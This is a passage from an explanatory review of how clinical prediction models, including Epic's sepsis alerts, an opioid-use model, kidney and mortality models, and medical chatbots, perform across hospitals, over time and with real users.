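Michigan treats unusually complicated patients, so version 1 may have done better elsewhere. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction* (2023) compared the model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022, when COVID-19 was also affecting sepsis alerts. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful where patients are less severely ill. If so, the alert helps least at the hospitals with the most sepsis. The three factors tend to occur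 together, so nine hospitals are too few to show which of them matters.

But the model can also perform poorly where the rate of sepsis is low. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested version 1 on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston, where 3.7 percent of patients had sepsis. Among septic patients with an alert, half the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

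The Houston figures also depend heavily on the period in which sepsis has to occur. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis follows within six hours, 7.6 percent of the 7,183 alerts were correct. Over the whole hospital stay the figure is 31.4 percent, but that includes alerts that came too late. The model's specificity was 95.3 percent and its negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who had no sepsis, was 97.7 percent. Random alerts that the researchers simulated scored slightly higher on both measures, at 95.5 and 98 percent.

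### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, a published definition that requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1, so the earlier results are still relevant.

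*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each tuned the model and switched it on. Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) each contributed one large referral hospital, Emory contributed six academic and community hospitals around Atlanta, and MetroHealth contributed a safety-net hospital in Cleveland. To make the sites comparable, the researchers found the score cutoff at each site that would catch 60 percent of the sepsis cases they analysed.

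| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning time (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

Version 1 ran silently on the same patients, with AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 and positive predictive values between 7 and 14 percent. Version 2 did better at every site and threshold, and its AUCs, unlike version 1's, were close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But each health system had already tuned version 2 on its own records, so the study was closer to a test on later patients at the same hospital than to a test at a new hospital. It can't show how the untuned model would have done at these sites.

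Alert thresholds don't transfer between hospitals. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. One likely reason is that each site ran a slightly different tuning of the model, so a score of 30 may not mean the same thing at both.

MetroHealth had the highest AUC but not the most reliable alerts. Its model had by far the fewest false alarms per patient without sepsis, but only 1.8 percent of the encounters analysed there involved sepsis, compared with 6.4 percent at OHSU. At OHSU's prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity would have made about half of MetroHealth's alerts correct.

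Wong and colleagues suggest that version 2 is better at finding sepsis that starts before the patient arrives than sepsis that develops in hospital, and that complicated patients at referral centres are harder to judge. Another explanation is that the sites included different numbers of easy comparisons. The median stay was about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, so most of their encounters were short emergency visits. It was about 22 hours at Michigan and 30 at OHSU.

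Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the northeastern US. The AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, who accounted for 74 percent of all sepsis cases. The lower figure is more useful to a hospital that wants an alert for its wards. The overall figure is higher because 68 percent of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and the model can easily score such patients lower than patients with sepsis. Zech's pooled pneumonia images inflated the AUC in much the same way, through pairs of patients from different hospitals.

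### Septic patients missing from the denominator

The 60 percent in the four-system study excludes some septic patients. Epic advises against using version 2's scores in a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available yet, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore discarded them, which also excluded every patient who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 9.8 to 30.1 percent of septic encounters, depending on the site.

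Such patients got no reliable warning before their sepsis began. Counting them as missed changes the share of cases caught:

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Septic encounters excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Caught, among those analysed | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Caught, among all septic encounters | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The AUC excludes the same patients. If they had been included and the model had ranked them no better than chance, Michigan's AUC would have been about 0.72 instead of 0.82. MetroHealth's would have been about 0.84, slightly below Emory's 0.86, so the order of the sites depends on the exclusion.

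Leaving these patients out is reasonable when judging how well the model ranks patients for whom it has the data it needs. No software can predict sepsis hours ahead in someone who arrives with it, and emergency staff may well recognise it without help. But the exclusion is not reasonable when estimating how many septic patients the alert will reach. The share of patients excluded also depends on how fast a hospital draws and processes blood, so two hospitals with identical patients and software could have different coverage. The Thai eye clinics had a similar problem with photographs that the software rejected as ungradable.

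### Three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues compared their model's scores with three definitions of sepsis that a computer can apply to patient records. Sepsis-3 is common in research. SEP-1 comes from the US government's rules for hospital quality reporting and relies on signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event is a surveillance definition from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and focuses on patients with sustained antibiotic treatment.

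| Definition | Septic encounters | AUC | Median warning time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 3.4 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 4.5 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 1.4 |

Every row uses the same patients and scores, yet the AUC varies by 0.09, almost as much as it does between the four health systems. Different definitions could therefore explain a good part of the gap between Epic's original figures and Michigan's 0.63, but probably not all of it, since the gap was at least 0.13.

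The sepsis definition that gave the highest AUC also didn't give the highest share of correct alerts. At thresholds chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms, 11.4 percent of alerts were correct under Sepsis-3 and 6.8 percent under SEP-1, mainly because fewer than half as many patients meet the SEP-1 definition.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test by Kamran and colleagues on version 2, counting only scores from before treatment. They report no significant loss of performance under any of the three definitions of sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, they had already set the onset of sepsis at the first culture or antibiotic, and under the Adult Sepsis Event at the first culture, antibiotic or organ dysfunction. Removing scores from after a culture or antibiotic order could hardly change those two results. The SEP-1 result is more informative because that onset doesn't depend on an order,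 and the AUC under that definition fell only slightly. But when they kept only scores from before the first lactate test, the AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

The four-system study supports the more favourable reading. When Wong and colleagues moved the time cut-off to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Version 2 seems to depend much less than version 1 on what doctors have already done.

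Some leakage remains in the outcome definition. Sepsis-3 counts a patient as septic only if someone ordered a culture and antibiotics, so an alert for a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected counts as a false alarm. A live alert can have the opposite effect by prompting a doctor to place those orders, which help make the patient a recorded case. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that the rate of sepsis at their sites did not change after the switch to version 2. But version 1 had already been prompting staff, so the comparison can't exclude an effect that both versions share. In the silent test at Mass General Brigham, alerts couldn't prompt orders, but an alert for unsuspected sepsis would still count as a false alarm.

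### One score per patient or every score

Most of the AUCs above use one score per patient, usually the highest before sepsis began or before discharge. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared this patient-level method with one that evaluates predictions throughout the stay. It used data from 31,951 hospitalisations at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals in and around Boston, where an untuned version 2 was running silently.

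| | Patient level | Prediction level |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per correct alert | 6 | 24 |

A hypothetical patient shows how the two methods differ. She becomes septic on her fourth day in hospital, and her score crosses the threshold on the first day, on the second day and three hours before the sepsis begins. The patient-level analysis counts only her highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, so she contributes one correct alert. The prediction-level analysis checks whether sepsis begins within eight hours of each prediction, so she contributes one correct alert and two false ones.

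For patients without sepsis, the patient-level method used the highest score from the whole stay. Their median stay was only 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for septic patients, so many of them had little time to trigger a false alarm. Tuttle and colleagues argue that this combination inflates the AUC. The method also requires knowing in advance who will become septic and when, which is not possible on a ward.

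However, 0.62 shouldn't replace 0.86 as the model's true AUC. Other researchers who evaluated every prediction found smaller drops. The AUC for sepsis within the next four hours was between 0.75 and 0.86 in the four-system study, and the AUC for the next eight hours was 0.84 at Mass General Brigham. Those hospitals had tuned the model, but the evaluation method probably matters too. Tuttle and colleagues started two hours after admission, calculated a separate AUC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, so they compared patients only with others who had been in hospital equally long. This makes the test harder because it removes the easy comparisons between new arrivals, who have most of the sepsis, and patients who have been stable for days. It is arguably a fair test of how useful the model is to a nurse who has to choose among the patients on one ward.

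The number of alerts that staff must check for each case varies just as much with the period allowed for sepsis to follow. In the four-system study, it was 24 to 69 within four hours, 21 to 35 within twelve hours and 4 to 8 at any time in the stay. The longest period suits decisions such as adding a patient to a watch list, while the shorter ones seem closer to what staff would expect from an alert that interrupts them.

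Hospitals often silence an alert for some hours after it fires. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and in their simulation an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts, though not the proportion that were false. But when Tuttle and colleagues applied an eight-hour silence, the prediction-level AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They think that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early on, and the silence that follows then blocks a correct alert. A hospital could test this on its own stored scores before choosing how long to silence the alert.

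### Errors that cluster by age

The Tufts study also breaks its patient-level results down by age, with one threshold of 25 for everyone:

| Age | Septic hospitalisations | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 of 7,647 | 35% | 99% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 445 of 16,485 | 59% | 91% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 550 of 7,808 | 67% | 68% | 0.75 |

More than half of the septic patients were over 69, the age group in which the model was worst at telling septic patients from others. That group accounted for a quarter of the hospitalisations and, by the figures in the table, about 60 percent of the false alerts. Staff on a geriatric ward could easily conclude that the alert is useless, while a hospital-wide report would still show an AUC of 0.86.

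The model ranks young adults well, but their scores rarely reach 25, and it missed about two in three of their sepsis cases. Because there were only 54 cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 24 to 49 percent. A lower threshold for this group would probably help and would add few false alarms. It wouldn't help the oldest patients, because the model ranks them poorly.

Wong and colleagues found a related pattern when they audited performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Performance closely followed each group's rate of sepsis, and they saw no group for which it was much better or worse than that rate would suggest.

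### Whether the alerts save lives

None of these validations measured whether the alert improved patients' outcomes, and a poor AUC doesn't strictly rule out a benefit. The most favourable evidence comes from a study of version 1 by Cull and colleagues. Dutta and colleagues report that, in that study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44 percent lower after the hospital introduced an alert that used the model.

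This was a before-and-after study, so other changes in the same period, such as new staff, a new treatment protocol or a milder season, could have contributed. Dutta and colleagues also raise the concern that the study used billing codes to find septic patients, and a hospital that is looking harder for sepsis will also record milder cases. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 septic patients die in the period before the hospital introduces the alert. Afterwards, 200 of 1,000 equally ill patients still die, but staff also diagnose 400 patients with mild sepsis, of whom four die. The odds of death fall by about a third even though the alert has not prevented any deaths.

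Kamran and colleagues cite a less encouraging study by Burgin and colleagues, in which septic patients got antibiotics no sooner when a hospital used version 1. This is consistent with the alert mostly following decisions doctors had already made. A stronger study would randomly assign the alert to some wards or patients and compare deaths among everyone admitted, so that extra diagnoses didn't distort the result.

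### An opioid model tested on US veterans

Sepsis alerts are difficult to evaluate partly because it is hard to define sepsis and to say when it began. A model that predicts prolonged opioid use after surgery has a simpler outcome, which is whether the patient gets at least one new opioid prescription between 90 and 180 days after the operation. Researchers developed the model at Stanford with the same general method as Epic's version 1. In *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025) tested it on the stored records of 397,150 patients of the Veterans Health Administration, the US health system for military veterans.

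The outcome occurred in 34.3 percent of the veterans and 14.7 percent of the Stanford patients. The AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.70. It was close to 0.70 in most groups, including patients with depression (0.68) and patients with other severe illnesses (0.69). It fell most, to 0.63, among patients who had received opioids in the year before surgery, the group at highest risk.

For patients with no such prescriptions, the AUC was 0.68. The overall AUC of 0.70 is higher than either group's because, as with Zech's pooled images, it also includes pairs with one patient from each group, and earlier opioid use is a strong predictor. A surgeon who already knows about the earlier prescriptions gains less from the model than the overall AUC suggests.

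At Stanford, the model had performed equally well across the groups, but this may be due as much to the size of the test set as to the model. The set had 8,301 patients, too few to detect small differences between groups, whereas with nearly 400,000 veterans even a difference of 0.01 was statistically significant.

Naderalvojoud and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which weighs correct warnings against false ones:

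net benefit = correct warnings ÷ n − (false warnings ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the threshold, the lowest risk at which a clinician would act. At a threshold of 20 percent, a false warning subtracts a quarter of what a correct one adds. Naderalvojoud and colleagues compare the model with treating every patient as high-risk. Among patients with earlier opioid use, treating everyone as high-risk stopped being worthwhile at a threshold of about 20 percent at Stanford and about 50 percent among the veterans. That policy always reaches zero net benefit at a threshold equal to the group's prevalence, whatever model the hospital uses, so the difference shows only that far more of these veterans went on taking opioids. Naderalvojoud and colleagues treat it as a sign of unequal usefulness, but the lower AUC and the model's tendency to underestimate risks below 60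 percent in this group are better evidence of a problem with the model.

Retraining the model on the veterans' own records raised its AUC to 0.82. The original model's AUC was only 0.04 lower for the veterans than at Stanford, but it was 0.12 lower than the retrained model's. The retrained model still performed worse for patients with earlier opioid use than for the rest, and Naderalvojoud and colleagues suggest building a separate model for them.

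## Studies of models over time

A model can get worse even in the hospital it was built for, because patients change, treatments improve and hospitals replace the software that stores their records. The model's alerts can also change what doctors do, and so alter the records researchers later use to judge it.

### Calibration drift

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models to predict which patients would develop sudden kidney damage in hospital. They trained each model with a different statistical or machine-learning method on the 2003 admissions to Veterans Affairs hospitals across the US. They then tested the models on admissions from each of the next nine years.

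*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the models kept ranking patients about as well as before, with AUCs of roughly 0.75. But the predicted risks were increasingly too high. Researchers use the term "calibration drift" for this gradual loss of agreement between predicted and observed risk.

Much of the drift coincided with a fall in the rate of kidney injury, from 7.7 to 6.2 percent of admissions. If this had been a pure prevalence shift, every patient's odds of kidney injury would have fallen by about a fifth. A patient with a predicted risk of 20 percent would have had a true risk of about 16.5 percent, and one with a predicted risk of 10 percent, about 8 percent. The AUC would have stayed the same, but a hospital that treated patients with a predicted risk above 10 percent would have treated some whose true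 risk was below 10 percent.

The drift can be much larger. EuroSCORE is a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011:

| | Average predicted risk | Patients who died |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the period | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| End of the period | 7.6% | 2.8% |

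Predicted deaths rose because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, while actual deaths fell, probably because surgery and aftercare improved. By the end, the model overestimated the risk of death by a factor of 2.7. A hospital with twice the average death rate would still have had fewer deaths than the model predicted. The AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so tracking it would not have revealed the overestimation.

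Some types of model may drift less than others. In the kidney injury study, overprediction grew over the years for the regression models but stayed small for the random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and the neural network. *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2018) similarly compared models predicting death within 30 days. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) reports that, in that comparison, a regression with a penalty on large weights drifted about as little as the random forest.

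The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a contrasting result from a study of hospital readmissions by Iwagami and colleagues. The study's logistic regression stayed well calibrated in later periods, while the predictions of its tree-based models were somewhat too extreme. Choosing a particular type of model therefore doesn't seem a safe substitute for checking its calibration periodically. Davis and colleagues recommend updating a model when its performance is changing quickly, not only at fixed intervals of a year or two.

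### Models that stayed stable

Tsai, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a model to predict which new residents of Taiwanese care homes would die within six months (*Development and Temporal External Validation of a Parsimonious, Interpretable Machine Learning Model*). They developed it on 23,901 people admitted from 2020 to 2023 and tested it on 6,216 admitted in 2024. The AUC was 0.89 in the development data and 0.90 in the later group, although the share who died rose from 22.1 to 28.7 percent.

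Calibration also held up well, apart from mild differences at the highest risks. This is more surprising, because a rise in deaths would normally make a model's predictions too low. A likely explanation is that the 2024 residents were frailer in ways the model's inputs captured, such as more hospital stays or greater weight loss, so its predictions rose with the death rate. However, the test covers only one later year and leaves out residents who moved away within six months and whose fate is unknown.

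*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at several hospitals and found no significant change in AUC over the years. Calibration shifted for some of the sepsis and delirium models, but not enough to affect their estimated usefulness for clinical decisions. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a review, cites an intensive-care model whose AUC stayed above 0.80 both in a later period and at other hospitals.

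A stable AUC therefore seems fairly common, and gradual change in patients and treatment doesn't necessarily ruin a model. But these studies mostly use stored records in a consistent format, so they would miss faults in live data and can't show what happens once staff act on the predictions.

### A change of record system

In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the software that stored its intensive-care records. The old system, CareVue, filed heart rate under the code 211, while the new one, MetaVision, used 220045. A model that took heart rate from code 211 would have no heart rate data for any new patient, even though nurses still measured it.

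Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, tested how much changes in health records over time affect model performance. They used 21,877 intensive-care stays from 2001 to 2012 in MIMIC-III, a public research database. To protect patients' privacy, the public version shifts each patient's dates to a random point in the 22nd century, so most researchers can't train a model on earlier years and test it on later ones. Nestor and colleagues obtained the real years.

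They trained four kinds of model to predict death in intensive care from the first 24 hours of laboratory results and vital signs. For each test year, they retrained the models on all earlier years. One set of models used the 181 original codes. For another, clinical experts combined codes with the same meaning into 68 groups, so that both heart-rate codes became one item. The table compares each model's first test year with its worst later year:

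| Model | Largest drop in AUC, original codes | Largest drop in AUC, grouped codes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a neural network designed for missing values) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

With the original codes, performance fell sharply after the switch. Annual retraining didn't prevent this, because the years before 2008 contained no examples of the new codes. Only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of new records. The new records lay outside the support of the training data, although the patients had hardly changed.

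Grouping the codes removed most of the drop in performance. For logistic regression it removed nearly all of it, which suggests that the new software hurt that model much more than a decade of medical change did. The neural networks' performance still dropped more than logistic regression's, so the codes weren't the only cause.

A random split would have hidden much of this. When Nestor and colleagues mixed all the years together, the random forest with the original codes had an AUC of 0.82. When they tested it year by year on future patients, the AUC averaged 0.76 and varied widely between years. The mixed training data contained records from both systems, which a developer working before 2008 could not have had.

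The drop of 0.29 is close to a worst case, because a hospital that replaced its record system would probably notice that a model had stopped receiving heart rates. Smaller changes may be harder to catch. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* warns that even routine software updates can change the definition of a variable, so the model still receives a number but its meaning has changed.

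### Research extracts and live data

A model can also perform differently on its first day of use because the live data differ from the data researchers tested it on. Research databases usually contain records that staff have had time to complete and correct, while a live model has to use whatever is in the system that day.

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) separated this problem from the effect of time. Their model at the University of Michigan estimates each inpatient's daily risk of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. They trained it on admissions from 2013 to 2017, then ran it silently on live data from July 2020 to June 2021. The live data covered 26,864 hospital stays, 188 of which involved an infection.

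A simple comparison with the previous year's research data would have mixed two changes, the later period and the new data source. After the year was over, the researchers therefore extracted the same 26,864 stays again from the research database:

| Period and data source | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
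| 2020–21, live data | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows use the same data source in different years, so the difference between them is the effect of time. The last two rows cover the same patients, so the difference between them comes from the data source:

total drop in AUC = drop due to time + drop due to the data source = −0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011

The AUC would have risen slightly over the year if the data source had stayed the same, but the switch to live data made it fall slightly. With so few infections, the total drop could easily be due to chance (interval −0.033 to 0.056), so the study is better evidence for the method than for the size of the effect.

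The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for an infection, 0 for none), so lower is better. Almost all of its deterioration came with time, which fits the calibration drift in the kidney injury models. Ötles and colleagues describe the calibration as fair, but that seems generous. Only 0.7 percent of stays involved an infection, and a program that gave every patient a risk of 0.7 percent would have a Brier score of about 0.007. A score of 0.189 implies that the model's peak risk estimates were typically around 40 percent. These estimates may be useful for ranking patients, but they are far too high to be read as probabilities.

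The live data went wrong in several ways. Doctors often cancel or change medication orders, so a list of orders from the same day can differ from the final record. Flags for abnormal laboratory results could arrive up to a day after the result. The live and research data sources also processed patient location codes differently. On 10 of 356 days, the live system failed to run at all. These failures accounted for 41 of the 46 stays where the live and research scores differed by more than 0.5, because the system had missed many days of each stay.

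To find out which differences mattered, the researchers replaced one group of inputs at a time with the version from the research database. In the first half of the study, correcting patients' medication history raised the AUC from 0.769 to 0.787, much more than any other group. They also changed the model to use the medicines nurses had given instead of the ones doctors had ordered. Faults like these are easier to fix than a change in the patients, because engineers can make the live data match the training data more closely.

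### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

The infection model at Michigan generally ranked patients better during the pandemic than before it. Ötles and colleagues suspect that stricter hygiene prevented many infections that patients would have caught in hospital, so a larger share of the remaining infections were of the kind that is easier to predict. Epic's sepsis alert, which ran in the same hospital, became so disruptive that Michigan switched it off.

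*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts from version 1 of Epic's sepsis model at four health systems, including Michigan. The study used a threshold of 6 at all four and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
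| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The share of patients with an alert rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with fewer of the healthier patients. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14 percent of the remaining patients. The drop in patients therefore explains at most 5 of the roughly 11 percentage points, and it can't explain why the number of alerts rose by 43 percent.

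Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* attributes the alerts to a change in the link between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues are more cautious. They didn't measure the model's accuracy, and they point out that the patients who remained in hospital were sicker on average. Many of the alerts may have identified people in danger, since more than a quarter of the patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died.

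A correct sepsis alert can still be unhelpful. Hospitals had mostly designed their response to these alerts around bacterial infections, and it may not suit a patient with a virus. Staff also had 43 percent more alerts to check during an emergency. Switching the alert off was probably right even if its accuracy had not fallen, especially since version 1 had given Michigan's doctors little useful warning before the pandemic.

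### How a model changes its own data

In the cases so far, something outside the model changed. A successful alert can also change the data by itself. Suppose a model divides 1,000 patients into 100 with a 40 percent risk of deteriorating and 900 with a 2 percent risk, and that both figures are correct without an alert. The hospital then switches on an alert for the high-risk group:

1. The alert fires for 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment.
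2. Staff treat all 100, and the treatment prevents half of the deteriorations. Only 20 patients deteriorate.
3. The record now shows 100 alerts and 20 deteriorations. The 20 patients whom the treatment saved look exactly like false alarms.
4. The hospital retrains the model on these records without taking the extra treatment into account. The new model gives the same kind of patient a risk of 20 percent.
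5. If the alert threshold is 30 percent, the alert no longer fires. Staff stop giving the extra treatment, and 40 patients deteriorate again.

After step 3, the positive predictive value has fallen from 40 to 20 percent and the AUC from 0.81 to 0.72. Both fell because 20 deteriorations were prevented, although one would expect the same figures from a failing model. Van Calster and colleagues note that nobody can observe what would have happened to the treated patients without the intervention.

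One model can also make another less accurate. If a kidney alert leads doctors to stop a harmful drug, the laboratory values that a separate model uses to predict death may no longer carry the same risk. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports on a simulation with intensive-care data in which models for kidney injury and death could impair their own performance and that of other models. The simulation doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals, where staff ignore many alerts and treatments don't always work.

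Van Calster and colleagues add that a model can change its inputs as well as the outcomes it predicts. Once nurses know that a measurement affects the model's alerts, they may take it more carefully. That is good for patients, but the model learned from the less careful measurements, so its predictions may become less accurate.

### Accurate models that harm patients

The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a harmful model can look successful. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to people with incurable cancer to relieve symptoms or prolong life. To spare some patients the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those its model predicts are most likely to survive six months. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours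 die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most.

With invented numbers, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind:

| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | 70 survive | 50 survive | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours are treated | 70 survive | 30 survive | 0.70 |

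In an example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a model predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will do badly. Withholding treatment from these patients makes the prediction come true more often, so the model's AUC rises even though twenty more patients die within six months. The researchers call this a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy.

They prove when it can occur in a simplified setting with one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and two kinds of patient. Before the model arrives, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only one of the two groups. If this changes patients' outcomes at all, the meaning of a change in AUC depends on how the hospital uses the model and on what it did before:

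| Whom the model selects for treatment | Treated before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The hypothetical deterioration alert belongs in the first row, where a falling AUC means that patients benefited, and the radiotherapy model belongs in the last. A hospital therefore can't decide whether to keep a model from its AUC alone. A high AUC before deployment, even in an external validation, isn't enough either, because harm depends on how the treatment affects the patients whose care changes.

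In real hospitals, doctors already choose whom to treat before a model is introduced, and they don't always follow its advice. But the problem doesn't require unusual treatments. In simulations with treatment effects that van Amsterdam and colleagues consider reasonable, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1. The risk is greatest where doctors use a poor prognosis as a reason to withhold treatment. The researchers cite the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer as a real score intended to prevent overtreatment of such patients, but they don't show that it has harmed anyone.

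When an alert directs a helpful treatment to high-risk patients, the main danger is that a useful model will look as if it is failing. Under the paper's assumptions, the AUC can't rise in that case if the treatment helps both kinds of patient.

Good calibration isn't a reliable sign of benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, its use has not changed the outcomes it predicts. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, which seems too strong if the predicted outcome leaves out something patients care about. If radiotherapy had done nothing for the survival of patients with fast-growing tumours, withholding it would have left survival and calibration unchanged but spared those patients the side effects.

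## Language models: from exam questions to patients

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to write text. Developers often test these models on written medical cases, in which a doctor has already picked out the relevant facts. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own symptoms may not know which facts are relevant. Moving from written cases to real users therefore crosses a deployment boundary, even if the model and the diseases stay the same.

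Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain, reported in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2026). They gave participants scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and asked what the condition might be and where to seek help. Some participants used a chatbot, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice* lists the models as GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which all came out in 2024.

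When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified relevant conditions "in the vast majority of cases", a doctor on the team writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2 percent, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients*. They did no better than the control group on either measure, and the doctor writes that they were less likely to identify the condition.

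The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) explains that users often didn't know what to tell the chatbot, and that slight differences in how they worded a question could lead to very different answers. The chatbots sometimes misinterpreted key details. They frequently mentioned the right condition but mixed good advice with bad, and users didn't always notice or remember the right part.

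As an invented example, suppose users give enough information in 70 percent of conversations, the model then names the right condition 95 percent of the time, and users pick it out of the reply half the time. Only 33 percent of users end up with the right answer (0.70 × 0.95 × 0.50). If the model always named the right condition when given enough information, this would rise to only 35 percent. A model that asked better questions or replied more clearly could help much more.

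The participants were not ill, so unlike real patients, they couldn't check a symptom that the scenario left out. Real patients may also be frightened or in pain. The models tested are old by now. The doctor's article says that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain, but it doesn't name the studies. Most of the tests of newer models below use written cases, so they can't show whether chatbots have become better at talking to the public.

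### Exam questions with an altered answer

Language models do very well on medical exams. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered between 95.6 and 97.2 percent of 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam. A model could score this high by working through each case or by recognising familiar combinations of question and answer.

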